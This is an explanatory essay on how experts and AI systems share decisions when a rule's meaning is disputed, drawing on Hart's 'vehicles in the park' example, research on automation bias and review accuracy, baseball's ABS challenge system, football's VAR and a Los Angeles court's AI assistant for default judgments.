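# Sharing Decisions Between Experts and AI When the Meaning of a Rule Is Disputed

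## Contested rules and the ways to share a decision with a machine

A contested rule is a rule that competent experts, given the same facts, apply with different results. Judges disagree about what a statute covers, doctors about whether an operation was medically necessary, muftis about what religious law permits, content moderators about where criticism turns into harassment. Institutions live with such disagreements by giving somebody final authority, the power to make the decision that stands unless someone appeals. That somebody has usually been a person. Organisations now give part of the work to software, which may check a decision, advise on it, draft it or make it. Whoever sets up such an arrangement has to settle who decides first and who can override whom. (To override is to replace the other party's output with a decision of one's own.)

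### Predicting, applying and interpreting

People who argue about what machines can decide often conflate three tasks: predicting an event, applying a rule whose meaning is settled, and interpreting a rule whose meaning is disputed.

Prediction is the easiest task to score. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reuses an experiment in which laypeople read short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be rearrested. A statistical model made the same predictions and was right in 67% of the cases. Researchers can score both the laypeople and the model by checking whether the police arrested each offender again, without anyone having to agree on what a law means.

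An example that lawyers still use illustrates the other two tasks. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. An automobile is plainly a vehicle, so a warden who turns one away only has to get the facts right (it is a car, and it is inside the gate) and apply the rule. A bicycle is harder, because she can know everything about it and still not know whether the rule covers it. Hart called the settled area the core of the rule and the debatable area its penumbra. If bicycles are vehicles, this bicycle must stay out, but deduction cannot establish that bicycles are vehicles, so someone has to take responsibility for choosing a reading. Hart did not think the choice was arbitrary, and held that an argument for one reading can be sound without being logically conclusive.

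*Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) illustrates the dispute with a rule banning vehicles from a park and a boy called Tom, who has a small bicycle. The park guard argues from ordinary language that a vehicle is anything that carries people. Tom's side argues from purpose that the rule is meant to keep the park safe and peaceful, and that a child's bicycle does not threaten this. Both are recognised forms of legal argument, and a competent lawyer could accept either.

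Prediction and interpretation are easy to confuse because people can predict how a rule will be interpreted. A model that forecasts how the local court will rule on bicycles is making a prediction, and the court's ruling will show whether it was right. A cyclist's lawyer may want this forecast, but it is much less useful to the court, which has to decide what the rule means.

The line between the core and the penumbra is itself open to argument. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply printed alongside Hart's article, asked about a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles excludes the memorial. Fuller's second example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man has fallen asleep sitting upright at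 3 a.m. while waiting for a late train, and another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A judge who fines the second man and frees the first departs from the ordinary meaning of "sleeping" but quite possibly applies the law correctly. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller's position as the view that the language of a rule could never settle a case by itself. Even if that view is too strong, it carries a practical warning that somebody has to sort the clear cases from the disputed ones, which also takes judgement.

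The person who interprets the rule may be a programmer. Janeček and Sartor describe two ways to build the rule against vehicles in the park into software. The program can ask the warden on the spot whether something is a vehicle, or the programmer can define every bicycle as a vehicle beforehand. In the second case, the programmer has interpreted the rule before any particular case arises, though from outside the program seems only to apply a settled rule. The warden then finds it hard to let Tom in with his bicycle unless the program allows exceptions.

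### Five divisions of work

Most ways for experts and machines to share a decision are one of five types, or a mixture of them. All five would work at the park gate.

- The machine decides and people may appeal: a camera fines every rider whom it classes as driving a vehicle, and the rider can take the fine to a magistrate.
- The machine drafts and an expert signs: a language model writes the ruling on the bicycle, and the magistrate reads it and puts her name to it.
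- The expert decides first and the machine checks: the warden turns the bicycle away, and software then flags that she let a similar one through last week.
- The machine advises before the expert decides: the warden's phone shows "vehicle, 80% likely" while the rider is still braking.
- The machine takes clear cases and escalates the rest: the gate opens for walkers, stays shut for cars and calls the warden for anything else. (Escalation is passing a case from the machine to a person, or from one person to a more senior one.)

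People tend to describe all of these as having a human "in the loop", which hides a difference that Baum and Laux (2026) make precise in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They call a person a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and a switch if the process runs without her but she can stop it or change the result. The test is what happens when she does nothing. Cases pile up if she is a gate, but if she is a switch, the machine's output takes effect and whoever objects has to make the effort to change it. In the case of the camera, that is the person with the fine.

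Baum and Laux also ask whether the person forms her judgement independently of the machine or through it. Together, the two questions sort the five arrangements.

| Arrangement | If no person acts | Does the expert judge before seeing the machine's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides, people may appeal | The output stands | No |
| Machine drafts, expert signs | No decision | No |
| Expert decides, machine checks | No decision | Yes |
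| Machine advises, expert decides | No decision | No |
| Machine takes clear cases, escalates the rest | Clear cases: the output stands. Escalated cases: no decision | Only if the system hides its guess |

The expert formally makes the final decision in most of these rows, but how much her authority matters depends on how the machine's answer affects her judgement.

### How people go wrong with a machine's answer

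Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, separates two kinds of error that it produces. A warden makes an error of commission if she turns away a wheelchair, without looking up, because her screen labels it a vehicle. She makes an error of omission if she lets a car through because no alarm sounded. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes weak from strong automation bias by what the person knew. In the weak form, she never checks contrary evidence that was easily available, which looks like negligence. In the strong form, she knows of the evidence and follows the machine anyway.

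Anchoring is the influence of a first answer or draft on the judgement someone makes after seeing it. The first answer can come from a person or a machine, and it can be right or wrong. Anchoring is therefore a more useful idea than automation bias when a rule is disputed, because a researcher can detect it without knowing whether the first answer was mistaken. She can give one group of magistrates a draft that bans Tom's bicycle and another group a draft that admits it. If the groups rule differently, the drafts influenced them. Having the expert judge first can reduce anchoring but doesn't always prevent undue reliance on the machine. Romeo and Conti report that people comply more with a machine when its answer comes first, but also that people who judge first can grow complacent when the machine then agrees with them.

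The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of algorithms. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe people who discount algorithmic advice after seeing it make a few mistakes. This distrust can greatly reduce accuracy. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a lie-detection experiment in which participants saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time but were right only 76% of the time themselves, so they would have done better by copying the model.

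Appropriate reliance means following the machine when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court filings, therefore counts over-reliance only where people with the tool followed a wrong recommendation and people without it got that point right. Measuring over-reliance this way requires a comparison group without the tool, which an organisation no longer has once it has given the tool to everyone.

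The last arrangement is nominal review, in which a person approves a decision without the time, information or power to reach a different result. Baum and Laux's definition counts a mandatory signature as a gate even if the person signs mechanically, so nominal review can satisfy a rule that requires a human in the process. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes up their taxonomy and concludes that a gate that people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, points out that real review uses up the same time, attention and expertise that the organisation bought the system to save, which is an economic reason to expect nominal review to be common. The paperwork will not show that a review was nominal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements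 "fictional human oversight" and proposes that organisations check directly whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to say no.

### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Suppose a machine makes a yes-or-no decision that has a known right answer, and is right with probability m. A reviewer sees each output and either lets it stand or overrides it. She overrides wrong outputs with probability c and right outputs with probability f. There are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always yields the right one.

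The final decision can then be right in two ways. Either the machine was right and she left it alone, which has probability m(1 − f), or the machine was wrong and she overrode it, which has probability (1 − m)c. So

final accuracy = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c.

Review changes accuracy from m, the machine's accuracy alone, by (1 − m)c − mf. The first term is the share of cases in which the reviewer corrects a machine error, and the second is the share in which she changes a right answer to a wrong one. Review beats the machine alone only if (1 − m)c exceeds mf.

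Now give the reviewer c = 0.4 and f = 0.05. She catches two in five of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides one in twenty of its correct outputs, which does not sound like a bad reviewer. Suppose also that she scores 0.80 when she works alone. In a thousand cases:

| Machine's accuracy (m) | Errors rescued | Right answers spoiled | Right after review | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 45 | 895 | 800 |
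| 0.8 | 80 | 40 | 840 | 800 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 35 | 785 | 800 |

With either machine, review does worse than the better party working alone. With the 0.9 machine, it gives 0.895, slightly worse than the machine alone. With the 0.7 machine, it gives 0.785, much better than the machine alone but still worse than the expert alone.

The first result comes from the ratio of c to f, which is eight to one. She helps as long as the machine produces fewer than eight right outputs for every wrong one, and at m = 0.9 it produces nine. Good machines are hard to review because nearly every output the reviewer checks is already right. The 0.7 result has more to do with anchoring. If her mistakes were independent of the machine's, she would have got about 80% of the machine's wrong cases right on her own, but after seeing its answer she corrects only 40%.

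When m is between about 0.73 and 0.89, the pair is more accurate than either party alone. It would be unwise to plan on staying in that range, because the calculation holds c and f fixed as m changes, while in practice reviewers' behavior changes too. Romeo and Conti note that people trust more accurate automation more, which makes reviewers less likely to notice when it fails. In the limiting case of nominal review, c and f are both zero, so final accuracy is exactly m and the reviewer's salary buys no improvement. A low override rate doesn't show that review is nominal, since a good reviewer of a very accurate machine also overrides very little. Planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches would measure c directly.

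Real figures show the same pattern. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews, in which the machine was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases the machine was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and people switched to the machine's answer in only 34% of those. In another 13% the machine was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their own answer in 80% of those. Using these averages in the sum above, people wrongly reject the machine's answer in about 14 cases in a hundred and rightly reject it in about 10. Their final accuracy is about 73 or 74%, better than the roughly 69% they would have reached alone but worse than the machine's. This estimate is rough because it averages very different tasks, but it agrees with the wider literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from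 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The results vary enormously from task to task, and an automated pipeline extracted them with only light human checking. But the same team found the same pattern in 2024, in an almost entirely different set of studies of mostly older systems.

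This counts against one common way of sharing decisions with a machine, in which a person looks at its answer and decides whether to believe it, but not against sharing decisions in general. Berger and colleagues tested an alternative in which a person and the machine answer separately, and a second person who has not seen the machine's answer breaks the tie when they differ. This method did better than giving a person the machine's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled, and it needed the second person in roughly a fifth to a half of the cases.

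Escalating a model's least confident items to people can also be more accurate than relying on either alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a model rated items with 87.7% accuracy, against 75.1% for human raters. On the items where the model was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, while a majority vote of the humans reached 71.3%, so sending them those items raised overall accuracy above the model's own. People seem to need to judge independently here as well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 such low-confidence items and showed some of them the model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

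However, a program's confidence is a poor guide to whether a rule is disputed. If its builder has defined every bicycle as a vehicle, the program will register no uncertainty about Tom's case, so it will not call the warden.

### When the right answer is in dispute

Every variable in the formula depends on a reference answer, which is used to score decisions. For rearrest, the reference answer is a police record. There is none for Tom's bicycle, so m, c and f lose their meaning. An override then replaces one reading of the rule with another, and nothing in the case file shows whether it corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one.

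Even a small amount of dispute can reverse the result. In the thousand cases with the 0.9 machine, the reviewer rescued 40 and spoiled 45. If three of those 45 concerned children's bicycles, a second panel, as competent as the one that wrote the reference answers, might have agreed with her on all three. Scored against the second panel's answers, the machine was right in 897 cases and the reviewed decisions were right in 898. Review now improves accuracy, even though the machine and the reviewer made the same decisions as before.

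So people who evaluate interpretation use substitutes. The most popular is the majority view of an expert panel, which gives m a value again so that the calculation can be done. This measures agreement with those experts. A nine-to-nothing vote and a five-to-four vote are both scored as one right answer, and a reviewer who sides with the four is counted as mistaken, so how evenly the panel splits is worth measuring separately. Earlier court rulings, which Janeček and Sartor list among the benchmarks in use, have more standing than a panel convened for a study because someone with authority made them, but they don't cover new kinds of cases.

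Appeal rates are convenient because organisations already collect them, but they cover only the decisions that somebody noticed, understood and could afford to fight. Most people will pay a small fine for cycling rather than spend a morning in court. An appeal judge who reads the machine's reasoning before forming a view may also be anchored by it, so a high rate of upheld decisions is weaker evidence than it looks.

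Consistency means giving the same answer to similar cases, and to the same case when it is asked twice. It can be checked without a reference answer, and it matters because people need to be able to foresee how a rule will affect them. But a system can easily be consistent and still decide badly. For example, a gate that blocks everything on wheels is perfectly consistent, even though it also keeps out pushchairs.

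Hart's account suggests that evaluators should judge the argument for a reading, since a reading can be sound without being provable. Some studies ask a jury of lawyers how persuasive each argument is. But language models write persuasively whether or not they are right, and Janeček and Sartor warn that the models' explanations are often superficial or misleading. Evaluators therefore also need to check whether the cited authorities exist and support the point.

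The last consideration is whether the people subject to the decision accept it. A park rule depends on most visitors following it without being asked, so whether a reading of the rule is workable depends largely on their acceptance. That acceptance depends on who or what makes the decision as well as on its content. Yasseri and colleagues report that people accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for criminal justice or moral evaluation, so cyclists may well reject a reading from a camera that they would have accepted from the warden, even if the wording were identical.

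## Baseball's challenge system for balls and strikes

Major League Baseball (MLB), the top professional league in North America, spent seven years testing its Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) before using it in the regular season in 2026. The system's cameras can track whether a pitch passes through a given region of space. Testing took that long largely because officials had to decide which region the cameras should check, even though the rulebook already defines one for calling balls and strikes.

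A pitcher throws the ball past a batter to a catcher, who crouches behind a slab called home plate. When the batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind the catcher calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

### The written zone, the called zone and the measured zone

The rulebook defines the strike zone as the space over home plate from the hollow beneath the batter's kneecap up to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his trousers, as he stands ready to swing. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball passes through that space. The sports site Defector notes that reasonable people can disagree about where the hollow beneath a kneecap is, and that high-waisted trousers might move the midpoint. Until 2026 the umpire's judgement was final, so any pitch he called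 a strike counted as one.

Umpires departed from the rule's text in consistent ways. The players' union's analysis, MLBPA's *ABS Challenge Strike Zone Comparison*, uses league data to show that they called a zone shaped more like an oval than a rectangle. They called strikes on only 50 to 70% of pitches just inside the corners. The zone also shrank when the pitcher was ahead in the count of balls and strikes and grew when he was behind, which helped whichever player was at a disadvantage. The league didn't hold umpires to the text either, and graded them against a zone measured from the belt buckle, with an inch of tolerance at the top and bottom.

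The zone that MLB (2025) announced for ABS differs from both the rulebook and the umpires' habits.

| | Rulebook | As umpires called it before 2026 | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between shoulders and top of trousers | As high as 55.6% of the batter's height | 53.5% of his height |
| Bottom | Hollow beneath the kneecap | As low as 24.2% of his height | 27% of his height |
| Shape | A volume over the whole plate | Rounded | A flat rectangle across the middle of the plate |
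| Varies with | The batter's stance | The umpire and the count | The batter's standing height only |

*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs league officials' reasons for choosing these departures from 18 interviews (seven with MLB executives and eleven with fans), league documents, and visits to test games and umpire training camps.

The league switched from a stance-based zone to a height-based one for technical reasons. It tried the stance-based zone in 2023, but its tracking system had no measurement point between the hip and the shoulder, and officials worried about unreliable data. Testers can measure a player's standing height once, before the season, and he can't change it by crouching.

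Officials chose the percentages by watching how they changed games. The rulebook contains no reason to choose 53.5% over 53%. Officials wanted fewer strikeouts and fewer walks, because fans like to see the ball in play. They tested zones with tops between 51% and 56% of the batter's height and found that a smaller zone reduced strikeouts but produced more walks. The final setting reduced strikeouts slightly.

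The league replaced the rulebook's three-dimensional zone with a flat rectangle because of curveballs, which can drop so steeply that they clip the front of the rulebook zone and still land in the dirt. The rulebook makes that pitch a strike, but umpires almost never called it one. An MLB executive recalled umpires warning that if they did, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". The league later moved the rectangle from the front of the plate to the middle. Like Fuller's truck on its pedestal, this curveball fits the words of the rule, but the zone exists to mark pitches that a batter can hit, and hardly anyone in the game thinks he should have to hit that one. Umpires used to make this exception pitch by pitch, and now the league makes it through the shape and position of the zone.

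A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire approved the system in September 2025. The owners had enough votes to pass it alone, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *MLB approves ball-strike challenge system for next season*. The league still consulted players and umpires at length.

### How a challenge works

*Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the league's guide for fans, sets out the procedure.

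1. The umpire calls the pitch a ball or a strike on his own judgement.
2. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call by tapping his cap or helmet within about two seconds. Managers can't challenge, and nobody may help the player decide. If the umpire thinks that somebody helped, or that the player waited too long, he refuses the challenge and the team keeps it.
3. The system compares the ball's tracked position with the batter's zone, and an animation on the scoreboard shows the result. In the league's 2025 tests this took about 14 seconds.
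4. If the measurement contradicts the umpire, the call changes and the team keeps its challenge. If the measurement confirms the call, the team loses one of the two challenges with which it started.
5. A team that has lost both can't challenge again unless the game goes into extra innings. It then receives one challenge for each extra inning that it begins with none.

If the cameras fail to track a pitch, the umpire's call stands and the team keeps its challenge. The cameras failed to track four of 88,534 pitches in the 2025 tests.

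Of the five divisions of work, this is the one in which the expert decides first and the machine checks, except that a player chooses whether the check happens and the machine has final authority. The measurement can't anchor the umpire, because he makes his call before anyone sees it. He also can't overrule it, so the quality of the final call on a challenged pitch depends entirely on the cameras and the zone the league gave them.

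### Why the league rejected full automation

The league also tried full automation in the minor leagues for several years, with ABS calling every pitch and sending each call to the umpire's earpiece. The best comparison with challenges comes from 2023 in Triple-A, the highest minor league. Blum reported in *What is a strike in baseball?* that every park used full automation for the first three games of a series and challenges for the last three. Batters walked 12.7% of the time under full automation and 11.5% under challenges, compared with 10.2% the year before with human umpires alone. Strikeout rates were almost the same in the two 2023 formats. More walks mean slower games, and the league had just worked hard to speed games up.

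The walks alone can't have been decisive, since the league could have reduced them by enlarging the zone, though that would have led to more strikeouts. Preferences mattered more. In a 2024 league survey cited by Wang and colleagues, 54% of Triple-A players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires and only 8% preferred full automation. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges, 30% human umpires and 23% full automation. The league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, called the players' preference "a key factor" in the decision.

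Players wanted to keep, among other things, the skill of framing, in which a catcher subtly moves his glove as he receives a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. People in baseball admire framing, though an outsider may see it as cheating, and full automation would have made it worthless. Umpires' views are less clear. Several executives told Wang and colleagues that some umpires would prefer full automation because the challenge system exposes their mistakes one at a time on a giant screen.

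### The first season

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and ABS overturned 5,686 of the calls. These Associated Press figures appear in KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The breakdown by role also uses counts from the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026).

| Who challenged | Challenges | Share overturned |
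|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 5,610 | 59% |
| Batters | 4,765 | 49% |
| Pitchers | 182 | 40% |
| All | 10,557 | 54% |

Subtracting the batters' and pitchers' challenges from the total gives the catchers' count. Catchers have the best view because they are still and directly behind the plate, while batters stand to the side and pitchers are in the middle of a violent movement. The overall rate rose to 59% in the first two rounds of the playoffs, according to KSL's *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, but those rounds included only 121 challenges.

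The 54% success rate depends as much on players' incentives as on umpires' accuracy, so it is not an error rate for umpires. Players challenge only calls they think are wrong, and they ration their challenges. They won 61% in the first three innings and 40% in the ninth, when a team has little reason to save a challenge and can gamble on a doubtful call.

By a rough estimate, challenges corrected between a sixth and just over a third of umpires' errors in 2026, raising overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. In the 2025 tests, 4.1 challenges per game amounted to 2.6% of the pitches that umpires called, which implies about 158 called pitches per game. Individual umpires got between 91% and 96% of calls right that year, according to the independent site Umpire Scorecards, so a typical game contained about 6 to 14 wrong calls. Challenges overturned about 2.3 calls per game in 2026.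 The estimate assumes that umpires were about as accurate in 2026 as in 2025, and it is loose partly because the 2025 scores used an older version of the zone. But measured against its own strike zone, the league clearly left most mistakes in place when it could have removed nearly all of them.

The corrections do go disproportionately to pitches that matter. In the 2025 tests, players challenged 6.9% of called pitches when either call would end the batter's turn, compared with 1.9% of first pitches. The corrections also depend on who is playing. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz came to bat 686 times without challenging once. In a June game, Freddie Freeman of the Dodgers was called out on a pitch he was sure was a ball, but he couldn't challenge the call because his teammate Andy Pages had used their last challenge on an obvious strike moments before. Pages lost so many challenges that his manager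 eventually banned him from making them.

### Whether the machine's zone is now the rule

Wang and colleagues argue that people should think of enforcement technology as the rule itself, not as an approximation of a written rule. They cite an old joke in which an umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothin' until I call 'em." If the same is true of ABS, evaluators should ask how players and fans experience the system instead of measuring how far it departs from the rulebook.

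Umpire Scorecards has reached a similar conclusion. Its *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains that the site now grades umpires against the ABS zone, because a zone that can overturn their calls is "the operative definition of a strike". The 2026 rulebook, which Defector quotes, still defines the zone by the batter's stance.

The argument is right about the league's choices but goes too far. Players leave about 97% of called pitches unchallenged, and on those the umpire's call counts, whatever the cameras recorded. And if the system were the rule, it could never be wrong, yet the league reports that its median error is 0.17 inches. Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto says umpires hate losing a call by less than a tenth of an inch, and at that distance the camera measurements can't reliably show which side of the line the ball was on. It is clearer to separate the definition of the zone,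 which the league chose, from the measurement of a particular pitch, which can be mistaken.

Experience is also an unreliable guide to the second of these. One fan told the researchers that ABS was "99% accurate" and credited the scoreboard animation, which shows the ball and the edge of the zone as perfectly sharp. The study provides little evidence of how the system feels to the people it governs, because the researchers formally interviewed executives the league had directed them to and fans from their own social network, and finished those interviews before the 2026 season.

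The league could have let the umpire's call stand whenever the ball was within the cameras' margin of error. This would probably have left more calls wrong, since umpires are much less precise than the cameras. In the union's data, umpires called strikes 22 to 44% of the time on pitches up to three inches outside the zone, away from the corners. There is little reason to defer to the human when a machine is better at measuring and everyone accepts what it should measure.

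### Football and the "clear and obvious error"

Baseball does defer to the umpire on other calls, such as whether a runner reached a base before the ball. Officials review these on video and overturn them only on clear and convincing evidence. According to KSL, teams challenged 1,294 of these calls in 2026, and officials overturned 52.9%, confirmed 18.8% and let 28.4% stand because the video wasn't conclusive enough to overturn them.

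Association football applies a similar standard, but to disputes that better pictures would not resolve. A video assistant referee is a person who watches replays of goals, penalties, red cards and a few other incidents. The assistant recommends a change only if the referee on the field has made a "clear and obvious error" or missed something serious. The referee keeps final authority and normally watches the replay of a disputed handball on a screen beside the pitch.

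The handball law punishes a player who deliberately touches the ball with his hand or arm, or whose arm has made his body "unnaturally bigger" when the ball hits it, meaning that his movement in that situation doesn't explain or justify where the arm was. Suppose a defender slides to block a shot and the ball strikes his trailing arm. Cameras can show that the ball touched the arm, how far it had travelled and whether he was inside the penalty area. Handball is a contested rule because two competent referees can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the slide justified the position of the arm.

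Deference makes more sense here than it would for a strike. If the assistant stepped in whenever he would have decided differently, he would only be replacing one defensible reading with another. Under the standard, he in effect judges whether a competent referee could have made the decision. The drawback is inconsistency, because two nearly identical handballs can lead to a penalty in one match and nothing in another, and both decisions survive review. Officials can also disagree about which errors are clear. A referee who walks to the screen already knows that a colleague thinks he got it wrong, so his second look is hardly independent.

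Football's closest equivalent to the strike zone is offside position, which depends on where the players' bodies were when a teammate played the ball. Software can help measure that, but it can't settle whether a player who stood offside without touching the ball interfered with an opponent. Defector observes that the presence of review may also discourage assistant referees from flagging offside in real time, whereas a baseball umpire still has to call every pitch.

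Football's lawmakers could make handball measurable by punishing every contact between ball and arm. Cameras would then settle nearly every case, but attackers would have reason to aim at defenders' arms. Baseball was able to define the strike zone by the batter's height instead of his stance because the new zone gave results close to what players already expected. A measurable handball rule would also have to give results close to what players expect, but neither the angle of an arm nor the distance the ball has travelled shows whether a player had a good reason to hold his arm where it was.

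## Los Angeles courts that use AI to check filings and draft rulings

Most of what a court must check before it grants a default judgment requires little interpretation, such as whether a date is in the file or whether two amounts match. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, has worked with Stanford researchers on an AI system that does this checking. Since February 2026, it has also been testing a commercial system that can draft rulings, a task that is much harder to supervise. The Stanford team has published a controlled experiment on the first system, but the court has published nothing comparable on the second.

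### What the court must check when nobody answers

A default judgment is a court order against someone who hasn't answered a lawsuit. In a debt case, the company that sued must wait at least 30 days before asking for one. With the judgment, it may be able to take money from the debtor's wages or bank account, or put a lien on the debtor's property, as California Courts' *What to expect if you default in a debt case* explains. Defendants in Los Angeles respond to only 6% of debt collection suits, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, so there is rarely a lawyer on the other side to point out that a claim is too old or the sum is wrong, and the court's own staff have to catch these problems.

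Some of these suits come from debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders or from one another. A debt may have had several owners by the time it reaches court, and the last of them never dealt with the borrower. California has therefore restricted default judgments for debt buyers since 2014 (Judicial Council of California, 2017). Under the statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a court "shall not enter a default judgment" for a debt buyer that hasn't met the statute's requirements. The complaint must state, among other things, the balance when the original lender wrote the debt off (the charge-off balance), the date of default or last payment, the borrower's last known address and every company that has bought the debt since the write-off. The buyer must support these facts with business records and a sworn declaration.

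Court staff in Los Angeles receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. The average file in the Stanford sample was about 55 pages long. The court's research attorneys, lawyers who advise its judges, spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers estimated this average from weekly requests and attorney hours, so the time spent on individual files presumably varies.

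The Stanford team audited 188 cases that debt buyers filed in 2023 and 2024 and in which the court granted judgment. It found that the court should have refused 4% outright, for example because the claim was too old or essential evidence was missing. In another 10%, the buyer's figures didn't match and the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the buyer should have corrected its complaint before getting a judgment. These last errors were technical, and the buyer could probably have fixed them, so the audit doesn't show that a third of the debtors owed nothing.

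The 4% amounts to seven or eight cases, and the true rate could easily be half or double that. The 10% is just as uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), audited 100 granted cases and found that only four called for a smaller award. But the court's leniency is hard to dispute. In the part of the sample drawn from requests for judgment, six cases had defects that should have blocked judgment, and the court granted it in all six.

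### How the Default Assistant works

The Stanford team worked with the court's judges and attorneys to work out what each legal requirement demands, and broke the requirements into yes-or-no questions. The rule on old debts, for example, becomes three questions: whether the complaint gives a date of last payment, whether a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether the buyer sued within four years of it. If any answer is no, the case fails the requirement. The software, called the Default Assistant, then processes each file as follows.

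1. It converts the filings, some of which are scanned images, into text and divides the text by page.
2. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables that bear on the question.
4. A conventional program looks for each quotation in the original file. It replaces the model's version with text copied from the file and discards anything it can't find.
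5. The model uses the surviving evidence to write a short explanation and a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied".
6. A member of staff sees the recommendation beside a link to the highlighted passage, and decides whether to accept it. The final decision on the case stays with the attorneys and judges.

Steps 3 to 5 are in that order because earlier research found that models make fewer unsupported claims when they gather evidence before they write. Step 4 ensures that every quotation is real, but not that it is the right one. For example, the complaint might give one date of last payment and a bank statement forty pages later might give another. If the software retrieves only the first of those pages, the attorney will see a genuine quotation supporting a wrong answer. The team reports that such retrieval failures were rare in the 20 cases it used for development.

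The attorney sees the Default Assistant's answer about a filing before she has formed her own, whereas baseball's cameras check a decision the umpire has already made. This is the arrangement in which a machine advises and an expert decides, so she may accept a wrong answer that she would have avoided alone.

### The trial with law students

To measure that risk, the team recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. A research attorney from the court helped design their 80 minutes of training. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to review cases with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same checklist and files, and up to ten minutes per case. Each student received 12 cases. If time ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied.

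Students' average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, rising from about 88% to 94%. They also spent nearly 13 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and suit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
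| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of owners | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

The accuracy improvements are statistically significant only in the first three rows, where the reviewer has to search many pages for a fact that is easy to recognise once pointed out. Tracing a chain of owners takes more reasoning even with the documents in view, and the time saved on it was not statistically significant.

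In six of the seven rows, students with the assistant did better than either students or the assistant alone. Most experiments that pair people with machines don't find this. But the advantage over the assistant alone averages about one point, and the team did not find it statistically significant. Students who copied every recommendation would have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement.

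Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But students working without it tended to get slightly more of those same points right, so wrong recommendations misled some people. This over-reliance affected few cases on any one requirement, but it appeared across the requirements, and the team concluded that it is hard to eliminate. Students gained more from correct recommendations than they lost from wrong ones.

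The earlier review formula gives a rough estimate of how well the students reviewed the assistant's recommendations. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant was right about 93% of the time, or 13 right answers for every wrong one. If students corrected a little over half of its errors and finished one point ahead of it, they must have wrongly rejected only about 3% of its correct answers. They were therefore roughly 17 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, a little above the 13 times needed to improve on the assistant's accuracy. The linked quotations probably helped, because a student can compare a date with a highlighted sentence in seconds. The published comparison has no group that saw recommendations without quotations, so it can't show how much the quotations helped.

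Accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes the students stopped making. Unaided students rejected far too many valid claims. When they decided that a case failed the requirement on last payment, they were right only 41% of the time, compared with 57% for assisted students. The court has the opposite problem and hardly ever rejects anything, so the most important result for its purposes is how often students caught defects that should block a judgment. Only 11 reviews in each group involved such a defect, of which unaided students caught eight and assisted students nine. The assistant helped more when buyers requested more than their complaint allowed. Assisted students caught 17 of 18 such requests and unaided students caught 11, though the assisted group also raised a few more false alarms.

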